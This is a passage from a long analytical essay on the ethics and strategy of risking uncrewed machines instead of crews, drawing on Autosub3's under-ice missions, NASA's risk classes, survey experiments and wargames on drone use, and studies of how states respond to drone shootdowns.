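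The result depends on the machine's price. With a $16 million Reaper in the guard's place, the threshold falls to 38%, lower than for the guard who values both lives equally. The argument therefore holds only if the machine is cheap or a firm rule forbids killing people to save equipment. The machine must also be alone, because an operator with a barracks behind the checkpoint still has a reason to shoot early, to protect the people inside.

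Goure points out that a drone's ability to circle gives its operator a similar chance to wait. Olsthoorn adds that pilots far from the battlefield may feel less frustration, peer pressure and desire for revenge. Distance does not necessarily make them indifferent, either. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who has studied British Reaper crews, thinks a fast jet's crew may be more emotionally detached from the people below than a Reaper's. But a chance to wait helps only if the operator takes it and learns from it. The Predator crew at Uruzgan watched the convoy for hours and still described it wrongly.

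In policing, the law strengthens the argument. American courts allow an officer to use deadly force against someone who seems about to kill or seriously injure the officer or others. When a robot goes to the door, no officer there needs defending, and police can let an armed man shoot at it while they keep talking to him. But in July 2016, after hours of failed negotiation with a gunman who had killed five officers, Dallas police killed him with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said that other options would have put his officers in grave danger. He may well have been right, but the case shows that police can also use robots to end a standoff by force, without risk to themselves.

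### Submarines under the ice

Outside war, some operators have worked out in detail how much risk to a machine is worth taking. Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sends robotic submarines called Autosubs beneath Antarctic ice shelves, the floating edges of the ice sheet. No crew could reasonably go there, and a vehicle that breaks down under hundreds of metres of ice cannot surface. Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in 2005.

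Its successor, Autosub3, weighed 3.6 tonnes and was almost seven metres long. Having lost one submarine, the centre tested this one more severely, and the engineers drove it hard in open water to find its weaknesses. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths (2009) count 67 faults in 42 missions, against 50 in 216 missions for Autosub2, although the two vehicles had travelled almost the same total distance.

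It planned to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in January 2009, to find out how warm deep water reaches the ice and melts it. The engineers estimated the chance of loss in three steps:

1. They gave outside experts a list of 63 past faults and asked how likely each would have been to destroy the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.
2. They averaged the answers, keeping optimists and pessimists apart. The experts disagreed widely. For faults under an ice shelf, the average answer ranged from 7% for one expert to 39% for another.
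3. They turned the averages into a curve of survival against distance. In a medical survival curve, each death lowers the curve. Here each fault did so in proportion to its danger, so a fault with a 40% chance of destroying the vehicle counted as four tenths of a death.

Separately, the centre's director set the highest chance of loss he would accept for each of four possible sets of missions. The method bases this limit on what the vehicle cost, what it costs to run and what a replacement would cost. The first estimates were far above his limits:

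| Missions planned | Director's limit | First estimate (optimists–pessimists) | Trial distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desired, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desired, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The team redesigned a motor unit that had failed on an earlier mission rather than ask the director for higher limits. They also decided to run the vehicle for the distance in the last column, somewhere they could still recover it, before sending it under the ice. Most of the danger came early, with the chance of survival on the optimists' curve falling by about ten percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only two in the next 70.

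*Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) gives the revised estimates as 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, exactly the director's four limits. The engineers had apparently looked for the shortest trial run that would satisfy him. His limits therefore determined how much testing the project did, and a director who cared less about losing the vehicle would have got shorter trials.

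Autosub3 completed three missions under the glacier without serious trouble. On the fourth it hit the ice 55 kilometres in, damaged its nose and found its own way back to open water. It had also found a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to map it. Three of the centre's experts judged that a fault like the collision had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. Adding this to the model gave an estimated 9% chance of losing Autosub3 on the extra missions. The director approved them, and both succeeded. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, who led the research, and his colleagues later concluded that the glacier had rested on the ridge until recent decades, and that its retreat had let warm water reach more of the ice.

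A vehicle with a 60% chance of being lost still comes back two times in five, so the safe return does not show that the estimates were accurate. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) acknowledge that critics had attacked earlier versions of the method for relying on one vehicle's record and on speculative judgements. The campaign does show that the operator decided in advance how much loss it would accept and then acted on that figure. It could do so with a clear conscience because it bore almost all the risk itself. A failure would have left some machinery and alkaline batteries under the glacier, where there was nobody to be hurt.

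### NASA's risk classes

Spacecraft can hurt people, at least at launch and on the way down, and NASA's rules address this. A directive that took effect in November 2024 sorts NASA's robotic missions into four classes, from Class A, with the lowest tolerance for risk, to Class D, with the highest (NASA, 2024). A typical Class A mission has very high priority, a high cost and a planned life of more than five years, while a typical Class D mission has low priority, a low to medium cost and a planned life of under a year. No single criterion determines the class.

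The directive does not apply to vehicles that carry people, for which NASA has set numerical limits on risk. It required the companies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the estimated chance of losing a crew to no more than 1 in 270. The robotic classes have no equivalent number, and according to an agency presentation, NASA (2023), the differences between them are more psychological and cultural than quantitative. They do affect spending. According to the presentation, NASA will tolerate large cost overruns on a Class A project to bring technical risk as close to zero as possible, but not on a Class D project.

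TROPICS, a group of small storm-watching satellites, was a Class D mission. New Space Economy's *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly… “Class D” Payload Explained* (2022) reports that the mission lost its first two satellites when their rocket failed in 2022. NASA launched the other four on a different company's rockets the next year. If the failed rocket had carried a crew, the programme would have been grounded.

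A Class D project may do less than other projects to protect its own mission, but not less to protect other people. The rules on launch safety, orbital debris and nuclear material are the same for all four classes. Class A spacecraft need backup systems for faults that would spoil the mission or hurt someone, while Class D spacecraft need them only for faults that would hurt someone. In the terms of the break-even model, NASA lets managers of Class D projects treat L as small, but not H.

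### Bystanders and the worth of the task

Strawser's principle needs a similar rule, and its first two conditions partly provide one. They forbid a commander to protect a pilot by unjust means or by making the world worse, but they do not specify how much added danger to a villager would be unjust. One answer came in 2005, when the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin argued that a state fighting terrorism may put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians outside its control. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on the condition that the weapons redistribute risk fairly, and they deny that a large enough total benefit can settle the matter. By their standard, the person under the flight path in the break-even example may have a legitimate complaint.

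The principle also assumes that the order is to pursue a "good goal". Strawser accepts that drones might tempt states into unjust wars, but thinks a prediction this uncertain cannot justify deliberately exposing a pilot to needless danger now. A blog post, *The Morality of Killing* (2012), objects that he assumes states would attempt the same missions whatever technology they had. If a state would not have flown a mission without a drone, comparing the drone pilot with an endangered pilot is beside the point, because no pilot would have been endangered.

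The objection is a good one, but it goes too far if applied to every task that exists only because of machines. Nobody would have sent people under Pine Island Glacier. Mapping the ridge there was worth a 9% chance of losing a submarine but not a crew, so it was right to use a machine. A strike is different if leaders had decided against it because the target hardly mattered or the intelligence was poor, since removing the pilot fixes neither problem.

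Strawser's principle is therefore most useful to a commander who already has a justified mission and must choose how to carry it out. A legislature deciding whether to buy a thousand drones faces a harder question, because the purchase will affect which missions commanders propose.

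## Whether people send a machine where they would not send a crew

Nobody keeps a list of the missions that commanders considered and dropped, so outsiders can't easily tell whether drones have changed what commanders propose. Most researchers have run survey experiments instead. They describe a mission, randomly assign each person a version with or without a crew, and compare approval rates. Because the assignment is random, a large gap in approval should come from the vehicle or from what people assume about it.

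### The same mission with and without a crew

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people to imagine that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. Their military wanted to send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance that the other side would shoot them down. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, almost 52% of the 259 American respondents approved of sending drones. For crewed aircraft, the report says approval "dropped by 10 percent", which would put it at about 42%.

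The ten-point figure may be a misprint. With about 130 people reading each version, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the vehicle made no difference, yet CNAS calls the result statistically significant. It also describes a 27-point gap on the next question as "much smaller". Both statements would make sense if approval had dropped to 10% rather than by ten points, a gap of about 42 points. Either way, more people would risk a drone than a crew. CNAS found a smaller but still significant gap among 263 Indians, and among 656 people it had recruited for their expertise, nearly half of whom had served in the military.

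The American and Indian respondents came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they don't represent either country. They also had to guess how much the flight mattered, whereas the earlier break-even example fixed the benefit at $3 million. At a 50% chance of loss, the operator in that example would send the drone but not the crewed aircraft, while nearly half the Americans would not send even the drone. People with a favourable view of robots were more willing to send one, but people who had worked with drones were no more willing than anyone else. Some of the gap may therefore reflect opinions of the technology as well as concern for a crew.

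Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve squadron commander, gave military officers a similar choice. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019) describes a hypothetical rival state that has threatened its neighbours and is developing chemical weapons. The United States plans to destroy its weapons factory with ground troops, crewed bombers or drones. There is a 50% chance that the enemy will attack the American force, and a "moderate" chance of success. Lin-Greenberg asked 78 officers at two Air Force colleges whether they would advise launching the mission, and 303 members of the public whether the United States should launch it. In a separate survey, he asked 1,609 people how far they approved of the plan, telling some that success was likely and others that it was unlikely.

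| Who answered | Ground troops | Crewed bombers | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| Public, would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Public, approve when success is unlikely | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| Public, approve when success is likely | 53% | 61% | 77% |

Among the officers, 17 of 27 would launch the drones and 8 of 26 would launch the bombers. The difference in the sample is 32 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 58.

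The officers' written reasons help explain the difference. Nine of the 27 who read about drones mentioned the low risk to American forces, and nobody in the other two groups did. One wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "are expendable to achieve a national interest". An officer who turned down the bomber mission suggested using a drone or a cruise missile instead, so the appeal for that officer was the lack of a crew, not anything specific to drones. Di Nucci suspects that drones are easier to use for some reason other than avoiding casualties. These answers are some evidence against that, though people do not always know or report their real reasons.

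The 303 members of the public were about equally willing to launch with any of the three forces. Lin-Greenberg suggests that they may have cared mainly about stopping chemical weapons, or known too little to judge the dangers. He also points out that citizens are not normally asked whether to launch an attack. The larger survey asked whether people approved, which is closer to what opinion polls ask, and the drone made a clear difference to their answers. How much the public considers a crew's safety seems to depend on how the question is asked.

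The officers and the public gave similar answers on drones, at 63% and 57%. On missions that endangered Americans, the public was far more willing than the officers to send ground troops. Lin-Greenberg notes that officers, unlike civilians, face the consequences of a failed mission. If that explains the difference, polls of the public will understate how much the absence of a crew matters to the people who plan missions.

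In the larger survey, approval of an attack depended more on its chance of success than on whether it used drones or ground troops. Better prospects raised approval of a drone attack by 37 points, and people preferred a promising ground attack to an unpromising drone attack. But replacing ground troops with drones still raised approval of an unpromising attack by 24 points, from 16% to 40%, and those are the attacks a country would be most likely to skip if it had to risk a crew.

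### Whether drones make people ignore the alternatives

In their own experiments with American respondents, Walsh and Schulzke also found more support for attacks by drones than for attacks by ground troops. They describe the effect as modest and attribute much of it to the safety of American personnel. A representative sample of American adults who read about an attack on terrorist compounds thought it about as likely to succeed whether drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops carried it out. Walsh and Schulzke had expected people to think drones more likely to succeed.

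Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard by adapting an experiment by the political scientist Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues. Hoffman's group had noticed that surveys about military action seldom mention any other option, which lets people assume that force is the last resort. When the group told people that an alternative might work, support for force fell. Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones create a moral hazard, mentioning an alternative should not reduce support for drone strikes, because people who see almost no downside to a strike will not care whether it is necessary.

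Their respondents, again from Mechanical Turk, read a news story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. The story varied in two ways:

- The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops.
- The US defence secretary called the decision either "easy", because the alternatives were unlikely to work, or "difficult", because they were likely to work.

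Respondents then chose one of four answers, from strong opposition to strong support. Walsh and Schulzke estimated the effect of good alternatives separately for each kind of attack. A negative coefficient means good alternatives reduced support. The last two columns show the coefficients as changes in the odds of giving a more supportive answer.

| Attack by | Respondents | Coefficient | Fall in odds | Plausible range of the fall |
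|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 381 | −0.67 | 49% | 24–65% |
| Crewed aircraft | 387 | −0.46 | 37% | 8–57% |
| Ground troops | 379 | −0.79 | 55% | 33–69% |

For someone with a 50% chance of supporting a drone strike, a 49% fall in the odds lowers that chance to about 34%. Good alternatives clearly reduced support for all three kinds of attack, including the one that put no American at risk. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not make the public more willing to fight unnecessarily, and that critics have overstated the threat of moral hazard, at least in public attitudes.

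The experiment refutes the prediction that people with drones stop caring about alternatives, but moral hazard can occur even if they still care. Suppose that good alternatives cut support for a ground attack from 45% to 30%, and support for a drone strike from 65% to 50%. The alternatives reduce support by 15 points in both cases, but support for the drone strike is still 20 points higher. Even with good alternatives, people are evenly split on the drone strike, while most oppose the ground attack. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can weigh the alternatives sensibly and still accept more force because it puts none of their own troops at risk.

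The break-even model leads to the same point. A good alternative lowers B because it reduces what an attack would add. If B falls from $3 million to $1 million, the operator's limit falls from 5.2% to 1.7% for the crewed aircraft and from 60% to 20% for the drone. Both limits fall by two thirds, even though the drone's operator still bears only a tenth of the harm to third parties. An operator can therefore have a serious moral hazard problem and still respond to alternatives just as Walsh and Schulzke's respondents did.

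Their experiment was also too small to rule out a weaker version of their own prediction, in which people with drones still care about alternatives, but less than people with ground troops do. The drone and ground-troop coefficients differ by 0.13, with a margin of error of about ±0.55. The true difference would have to be about 0.79, as large as the entire effect for ground troops, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could reliably detect complete indifference to alternatives, but it could easily miss a moderate weakening. The order of the estimates gives little support to either theory, because alternatives mattered least for crewed aircraft, where the risk to Americans lies between the other two.

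The news story's examples of alternatives were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and airlifting more Iraqi troops to the bridge. Walsh and Schulzke treat these as peaceful options, but the battle would go on, with Iraqis doing more of the fighting. Shaw counted this kind of reliance on local allies as a way of moving risk away from Western soldiers. Someone who wanted other people to bear the danger could have preferred the alternatives for that reason.

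Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that opinion data cannot test every kind of moral hazard. Neither their bridge experiment nor Lin-Greenberg's factory experiment varied the harm to people nearby or who would bear it, although at least one of Lin-Greenberg's respondents worried that bombing the factory might set off the chemical weapons. The extra support for drones could be a sensible response to safer missions or a willingness to risk other people's lives, and these experiments cannot show which.

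### From approving a mission to ordering one

Survey respondents risk nothing and don't have to debate their answers with anyone, so Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame. Seven teams of military participants planned a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border. The rival state had moved air defences nearby and threatened to act against aircraft that came close. Each team could use either a crewed MC-12 (the plane in the break-even example) or a Predator drone with similar sensors.

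Six teams sent only the Predator. The seventh also sent a crewed aircraft, believing that the enemy was less likely to fire on an aircraft with people aboard. Every team wanted to avoid American casualties, and some participants also worried about prisoners being shown on television or a dangerous rescue. One participant joked, "who do you write a letter to if a drone is shot down?" Another suggested using the Predator as bait.

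The teams strongly preferred to risk a machine, but they had orders to plan a flight. The wargame is therefore good evidence that officers will replace a crew with a drone, but it does not show much about whether they would have flown at all without one. Two teams took steps to protect the Predator, so they still placed some value on it. The experiments test whether people will risk an aircraft because nobody is aboard. None varied the drone's price, so they do not show whether people would risk a $35,000 drone more readily than a $16 million one. They also involve remotely piloted aircraft, so they cannot show whether officers would trust an autonomous weapon with the same mission.

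In CNAS's *Weird Birds* (2018), Loren DeJonge Schulman, who worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff under Obama, recalls that civilians in senior meetings routinely proposed sending a drone, though proposing an F-35 fighter or a special forces team in the same way would have surprised people. For CNAS's *Behind The Magical Thinking* (2018), Schulman interviewed former senior officials, mostly from the Obama administration. The study concludes that the greatest attraction of drones was that they "create options where there were none", or none that were acceptable. Obama's officials required senior officials to supervise the strikes because they worried that drones might lower the threshold for using force.

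These accounts come from people who took part in the decisions, and they notably concede the point even though it does not flatter them. Their accounts also complicate the idea that drones are expendable. The officials' biggest frustration was the shortage of drones, and at first they tended to underestimate how much drones cost and how much support they needed. An operator who underestimates a machine's cost will take too much risk, even if the operator pays for every loss.

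Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked whether a president's attitude to risk affects the choice between crewed and uncrewed weapons. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, studied George W. Bush and Obama during the Afghanistan War, from 2001 to 2013. They measured each man's attitude with a technique called verbs-in-context. In its standard form, the analyst works through a leader's public statements in three steps:

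1. Pick out the verbs and note whether the leader's own side or someone else is acting.
2. Sort the actions on a scale from hostile to cooperative, with punishing at one end and rewarding at the other.
3. See how the leader's own actions are spread across the scale. A leader who spreads them evenly counts as averse to risk, because that leader keeps several options open. A leader who keeps to one kind of action counts as more willing to take risks.

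Macdonald and Schneider found that when choosing between crewed and uncrewed weapons, Bush's attitude to risk changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed much the same. In a later essay, *How Will Trump Wage War?*, they wrote that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed options. Uncrewed strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

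If Macdonald and Schneider are right, drones appeal most to leaders who dislike risk, because drones let them act without endangering a pilot. This plausibly explains Obama's use of drones, but two presidents are a very small sample, and speechwriters choose many of the verbs a president uses. Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge that Obama also had more and better drones than Bush. Their essay further weakens the link between disliking risk and using drones. They thought Donald Trump more willing to take risks than Obama, but in his first weeks Trump ordered both drone strikes in Yemen and a commando raid there in which an American sailor was killed. Leaders with quite different attitudes to risk may all find drones useful.

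*Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real decisions by examining the dates of American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Under Obama, the weekly incidence of strikes averaged 76%, and it rose by an estimated 35 percentage points in the five weeks before a national election. If incidence means the share of weeks with a strike, those figures add up to more than 100%, so the size of the estimate should be treated with caution. There was no such rise in crewed airstrikes, or in drone strikes under Trump, who left more of the decisions to the military.

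Alfano and colleagues used cloud cover to check that politics was responsible. Clouds make drone strikes difficult and have nothing to do with American elections. According to leaked documents, the military had 60 days to carry out a strike once the president had approved it. If Obama was approving extra strikes before elections, bad weather should have pushed some of them later in the 60 days or into other countries. They found both. In the weeks before an election, unusually cloudy skies over three of the countries were followed by more strikes in the fourth, but not during the rest of the year.

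After elections, the strikes returned to their usual level. If Obama had only moved planned strikes earlier, the number should have temporarily fallen below that level, so at least some of the extra strikes before elections seem to be ones that would not otherwise have happened. This fits the prediction that leaders will accept weaker justifications for attacks that put no crew at risk. But Obama's presidency covered only four national elections, or about 20 pre-election weeks. The White House also controlled drone strikes more closely than most crewed ones, which would have made them easier to time even if the aircraft had carried crews.

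The same study is relevant to how well opinions predict decisions. If a president times drone strikes to please voters, their preference for drone strikes over crewed ones can affect his decisions. Public opinion can also restrain a president. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, an article based on a 2021 survey experiment, reports that public anger over strikes in Pakistan encouraged Obama to adopt his "near certainty" rule on civilian deaths. But many drone operations are secret, and voters cannot judge strikes they never hear about. In those cases the views of officers and officials matter more, and the officers in Lin-Greenberg's research were more sensitive to a crew's safety than the public was.

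The survey results are therefore a better guide to which vehicle a government will choose than to how many missions it will launch. Officers, officials and most of the public samples were more willing to use force when it endangered no crew. But the 32-point gap among Lin-Greenberg's officers doesn't mean that a government with drones will launch twice as many attacks. Senior leaders decide which scenarios reach officers like these, and in real crises a drone and a bomber seldom have the same chance of success.

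### Whether states with drones start more disputes

About 100 countries now have military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. If drones make leaders readier to use force, we might expect countries that acquire them to get into more disputes. Lin-Greenberg claims in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones do make confrontations more frequent, although fewer of them grow into larger conflicts.

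Comparisons between countries have not yet confirmed the first part of that claim. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, compared militarily weak states with and without combat drones, using records of crises and armed conflicts from 2000 to 2020. After accounting for differences in wealth, military power, type of government and alliances, it found no direct link between having drones and how many conflicts a state was in.

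This is weak evidence that drones make no difference. Hung began with the possibilities that drones might embolden a small state to start conflicts or might frighten off its enemies. If both happened, the effects could cancel out. Surveillance drones might also calm some disputes for reasons unrelated to their expendability. They can show each side what the other is doing along a border, which makes a surprise attack harder, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

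Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem are more likely to want drones, so a simple comparison could find more conflict among drone owners even if the drones had caused none of it. One way round this is to compare each country before and after it acquires drones, while allowing for worldwide trends. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive*, by Joshua Schwartz and his co-authors, used this approach among others for 2001 to 2019, by the end of which 18 countries had armed drones. It found that armed drone programmes were associated with statistically significant falls in terrorism. It did not test whether the same countries started more disputes with other states.

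If fear of casualties at home restrains leaders, countries that draft their citizens should be slower to start conflicts than countries with volunteer armies. Max Margulies, of the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, reported in the Journal of Peace Research that he found no sign of this. If anything, countries with conscription were more likely to start a conflict. The finding counts against Kant's idea that citizens who share the burden of war will prevent it, but it isn't decisive, because a government that expects to fight has a reason to introduce conscription. Conscription is also an imperfect comparison for drones, which remove the crew altogether instead of changing whose lives are at risk.

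Drones may have made the most difference in small incursions. Lin-Greenberg notes that Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of spying on Pakistan but rarely sent them across the border. In 2017, after building up its drone fleet, Iran flew drones into Pakistan several times, and Pakistani fighters shot one down that June. Russia has also frequently flown drones into NATO territory, although it sent three crewed fighters into Estonian airspace in September 2025, so the risk to a crew does not always deter a government. Small incursions are also the hardest to count, because governments publish little about them and a database of crises and armed conflicts would miss many of them.

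## What follows when a machine is lost

In June 2017, a Pakistani fighter shot down an Iranian drone without causing serious escalation between the two countries. Shooting down a jet might have, because its pilot could have been killed or captured. Erik Lin-Greenberg bases an argument on this difference, which he calls remote-controlled restraint. He accepts that governments send drones where they would not risk a crew. But he argues that they are less likely to retaliate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, so fewer confrontations grow into wars.

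In the break-even model, a shootdown that starts a war greatly increases H, the harm to third parties. If Lin-Greenberg is right, H is lower for a drone than for a crewed aircraft on the same mission in a crisis. Operators could then fly more of these missions and still do less harm overall, depending on how many more they fly and how much calmer the response to a shootdown is.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gives two reasons to expect a calmer response to the loss of a drone. First, governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack and tend to match the response to the loss, so a small loss seems to call for little retaliation. Second, anger makes people readier to take risks for revenge, and a wrecked machine seldom arouses it. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, since the enemy has no prisoner to show on television. Lin-Greenberg limits the claim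 to drones that replace crewed aircraft in a crisis between states. He expects the restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down, and to weaken sooner in a country that has few of them.

### Seven wargames and a survey of officers

Lin-Greenberg ran his main test in September 2017 with 28 participants who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave every team the same crisis between two invented countries. Katunia, which has a territorial dispute with an American ally called Dakastan, uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. The wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

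None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes either way, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft. The result is therefore probably not luck, though seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

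All four drone teams responded to the shootdown. One moved later flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned to escort its next drones with fighters, and warned that it would use force if attacked again. A third issued a formal protest, raised the alert level and sent another reconnaissance flight, while the fourth staged a show of force. Players worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing. But they did not think the loss justified killing anyone, and one Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

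Of the three teams that lost a crew, two planned to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three would have sent troops into Katunia for the remains, although they knew that this broke international law and could widen the conflict. The F-15E rescue in Iran in April 2026 shows that this danger is real, because anyone sent in after a lost crew may need rescuing too.

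The players' language suggests that anger had some influence. People on the drone teams made jokes, such as "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Yet every team spent most of its discussion on how to prevent another attack. Even the teams that chose strikes tried to limit the bloodshed, and one targeted aircraft hangars for that reason.

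The wargames compared a lost machine with four deaths, so they can't show whether a crew still matters if it survives. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar shootdown. Some read about a drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five increasingly strong responses: no action, a protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose a stronger response for the crewed aircraft than for the drone, even when the pilot was rescued.

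So officers do not retaliate simply in proportion to the number of people killed. They may care about the danger the pilot was in, or think that firing at a person is different in kind from firing at a machine. Price is a less likely explanation. An MC-12 costs about four times as much as a Predator, but the teams that lost an MC-12 talked about the crew and did not mention the cost.

All the players responded to an American loss, and none of them faced a real enemy or an angry public. US officers often told Lin-Greenberg in interviews that they were unwilling to lose aircraft, but he told Military Times that they might calculate differently in a simulation. He had not repeated the study with foreign officers, though he had met a retired Chinese officer who talked about drones and crewed aircraft much as Americans do.

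### Whether shootdowns would multiply

In the 2016 CNAS survey, 72% of American respondents said they would approve of shooting down drones that a rival sent into disputed territory, compared with 45% for crewed aircraft. If the rival had shot down an American drone, 23% would approve of retaliating by shooting down the rival's next military aircraft in the area, crewed or not. That figure rose to 64% if the rival had shot down a crewed American aircraft.

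These answers create a difficulty for Lin-Greenberg. The restraint that makes each lost drone less dangerous also makes drones safer to shoot at. Approval ratings are not probabilities, but treating them as if they were gives a rough idea of how the two effects compare:

| For each aircraft sent | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival shoots it down | 72% | 45% |
| Chance that its owner then retaliates | 23% | 64% |
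| Chance of a shootdown followed by retaliation | 17% | 29% |

On these figures, a drone flight is less dangerous than a crewed one, but total retaliation rises if a country sends drones more than about 1.7 times as often as it would send crews. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how CNAS's ambiguous figure on sending aircraft is read. If approval was 42% for sending a crew and 52% for a drone, drones go out only 1.2 times as often and total retaliation falls. If approval for a crew was 10%, drones go out five times as often and total retaliation triples. Even then, fewer people might die, since many of the lost aircraft would be empty.

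The restraint was also weaker in some groups. Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a drone, and their answers for drones and crewed aircraft did not differ by a statistically significant amount. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed Indians to such clashes. Respondents who had served in the military were more willing than others to retaliate for a drone, but no more willing to retaliate for a crewed aircraft. That fits poorly with the reaction of the military players who laughed off a lost Predator, although they too wanted to respond in some way.

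The Center for New American Security's *Game of Drones*, a two-day wargame in October 2015, supports the fear that incidents will multiply. Its teams played 12 scenarios as major powers, a minor power or an armed group. The state teams did not hesitate to shoot down drones over their own territory. They also tried escorting drones out, as fighters do with stray aircraft, but struggled because they did not know how to contact the operator. The organisers concluded that drones reduced the risk of each operation but increased the political and strategic risk, because teams entered conflicts they might otherwise have avoided. They also warned that a country might try to get its own drone shot down to make its rival look like the aggressor.

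Lin-Greenberg accepts part of this. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. But he argues that a muted response still keeps each incident small.

A drone can also be a weaker warning because it is expendable. One team in the 2015 game preferred a crewed patrol plane because an attack on it would more clearly identify the attacker as the aggressor. Similarly, when Lin-Greenberg asked players to plan a show of force after a missile test, some chose a B-2 bomber over an uncrewed version because the crew gave the United States "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. A government that wants to deter a rival may therefore have a reason to put people in danger deliberately.

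### Shootdowns outside the laboratory

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a drone that had strayed over its border from Syria. American officials suspected that it was Russian, but Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. According to Lin-Greenberg, Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, bombed a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and curbed tourism to Turkey.

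The two cases are unusually good evidence because they involve the same countries only weeks apart, but they differ in more than whether a pilot was aboard. Russia could deny owning the drone, and the jet was a much more capable weapon. By November, Russia may also have felt that it had already let one incident pass. Its military response to the pilot's death targeted Turkey's allies in Syria but not Turkey itself.

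Iran has tested American restraint more than once. In 2012 it reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator over the Gulf. The United States sent diplomatic notes and began escorting Predators with F-22 fighters. The escorts put pilots back within range, which undid part of the benefit of using a drone. Lin-Greenberg was somewhat reassured that Iran had not then attacked crewed aircraft. But in June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone that cost $130 million, more than seven times the price of an MC-12.

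Donald Trump stressed that the Navy drone had carried nobody and said a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump also said that he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The episode strongly supports the idea that a crew matters more than money, but it gives weaker support to the idea that losing a drone is safe, because the two countries came very close to a much larger clash.

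During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft, crewed and uncrewed, outside combat zones. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. But most losses of crewed aircraft led only to strongly worded messages. If governments usually avoid military action even after losing a crew, there is less room for drones to make their responses more restrained.

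The Soviet Union captured the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. In MIT News, Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very probably have gone ahead if Powers's plane had been a drone, because both governments could have kept silent.

Lin-Greenberg's experiments gave every team the same mission, which helps answer the objection that leaders react less to losing drones because they send them on less important missions. His other reply, that China uses drones over contested seas and the United States has sent them to the Baltic region, is weaker. It shows that drones go to dangerous places, but not that the particular flights mattered as much as crewed ones.

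European governments have recently treated drones and crewed aircraft much as CNAS's respondents did. They typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter NATO territory, but when three Russian fighters flew over Estonia, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

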